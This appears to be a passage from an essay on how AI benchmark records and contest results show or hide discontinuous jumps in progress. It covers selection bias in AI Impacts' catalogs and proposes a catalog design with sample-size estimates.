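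Greenblatt mentions one exception, residual connections, which let signals skip some of a network's layers and seem to have beaten the ImageNet record by a wide margin. He thinks teams do go well past the record when they easily can, but that this is uncommon. A reader replied that papers reporting small gains add points along the curve but don't prevent a jump when someone has a good enough idea.

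The argument should apply less to contests than to leaderboards. Entrants in ImageNet in 2012 or CASP in 2020 didn't know what their rivals would submit, so they had good reason to keep improving their programs until the deadline. A team trying to beat a published record knows the score it has to exceed. If smoothing is common, leaderboard records should fall just above the previous best more often than winning contest scores do. Ott and colleagues' data could provide the leaderboard scores for this comparison.

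A new method can also take over without a jump in the record if it starts weak. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) found that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and that the technology then improves quickly. Suppose an old method holds the record and gains 2 points a year, while a new method starts 10 points behind and gains 6 points a year. The new method catches up after two and a half years, and from then on the record rises by 6 points a year instead of 2. The record never jumps, and the new method's first use doesn't appear in it.

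In a comment on Korzekwa's post, a reader objected that many of its examples came from AI Impacts' work on discontinuities. That selection would leave out important technologies that developed without jumps, and a pattern found in technologies with jumps might not hold for the ones left out.

### Long-studied problems and famous successes

Grace's 2013 study covered problems such as factoring and SAT solving, which people had worked on for decades. Long effort tends to use up the easy gains, so progress in these series may be smoother than in AI as a whole. Her 2020 update lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them. The neglected benchmarks discussed earlier suggest that they might. If so, a catalog of long-studied problems understates the rate of discontinuities in AI generally, though perhaps not for the tasks that developers care about most.

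A series may also be chosen because it contains a famous event. AI Impacts examined ImageNet because of AlexNet. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' list of suggested research projects, which singled out Go programs as a particularly important case to check. This has not inflated AI Impacts' count for AI, because AlexNet's jump fell short of the ten-year threshold and Go is not among the 38 trends. Grace's impression was that, in technology generally, an invention's fame and the size of its jump were only loosely related.

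Fame probably distorts the evidence about what causes jumps more than it distorts the number of jumps counted. AlexNet became famous partly because its approach later succeeded in speech, language and protein structure. If an equally large jump had come from a method that led nowhere else, fewer people would remember it. Lists of memorable jumps therefore favor methods that move easily between fields. Researchers have also documented where the famous methods came from, while a method borrowed from another field may go unnoticed if it produced an obscure record.

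### A better design

A catalog that could answer the question about imported methods would need four things:

- **A list of series fixed in advance.** The researchers could take every benchmark released before a certain date, including abandoned ones, or draw a random sample.
- **One rule for the earlier trend.** They would choose the scale, the starting point and the threshold before looking at the records, and note which series had room for a jump of that size.
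- **Recorded causes for every record.** Someone would list the main technique, its earlier successes, the hardware and the team, ideally without knowing how large the improvement was.
- **New methods that arrived without a jump.** The catalog would include each first use of an imported method, whatever happened to the record.

The catalogs most lack this last kind of information. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 new records and find 40 jumps, 30 of which followed an imported method. The table shows how much the interpretation of these counts depends on the other 960 records.

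| | Records after an import | Jumps among them | Other records | Jumps among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports are common | 750 | 30 (4%) | 250 | 10 (4%) |
| Imports are rare | 130 | 30 (23%) | 870 | 10 (1%) |

In both rows, three quarters of the jumps follow an import. Imports make no difference to the chance of a jump if they are common, but if they are rare, a record that follows one is about 20 times as likely to be a jump as other records. Studying only the 40 jumps could not show which row is right.

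If 8 percent of series contain a jump, 200 series would yield 16 jumps, and the estimated share that followed an import could be off by about 25 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that error to 10 points would take nearly 100 jumps, or about 1,200 series. Ott and colleagues had 1,935 benchmarks with results from at least three dates, which may be enough, although many of those series are too short for a reliable trend.

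Researchers could save work by examining every jump and only a tenth of the ordinary records. Because they would set the sampling rates themselves, they would know k exactly and could correct for it.

Even a complete set of records would leave out imported methods that never set a record. Contests are the best place to look for these methods, because the organizers of ImageNet, CASP and the SAT competition also kept results for losing entries. Those results could show how often a newly imported method entered and finished in the middle of the rankings.
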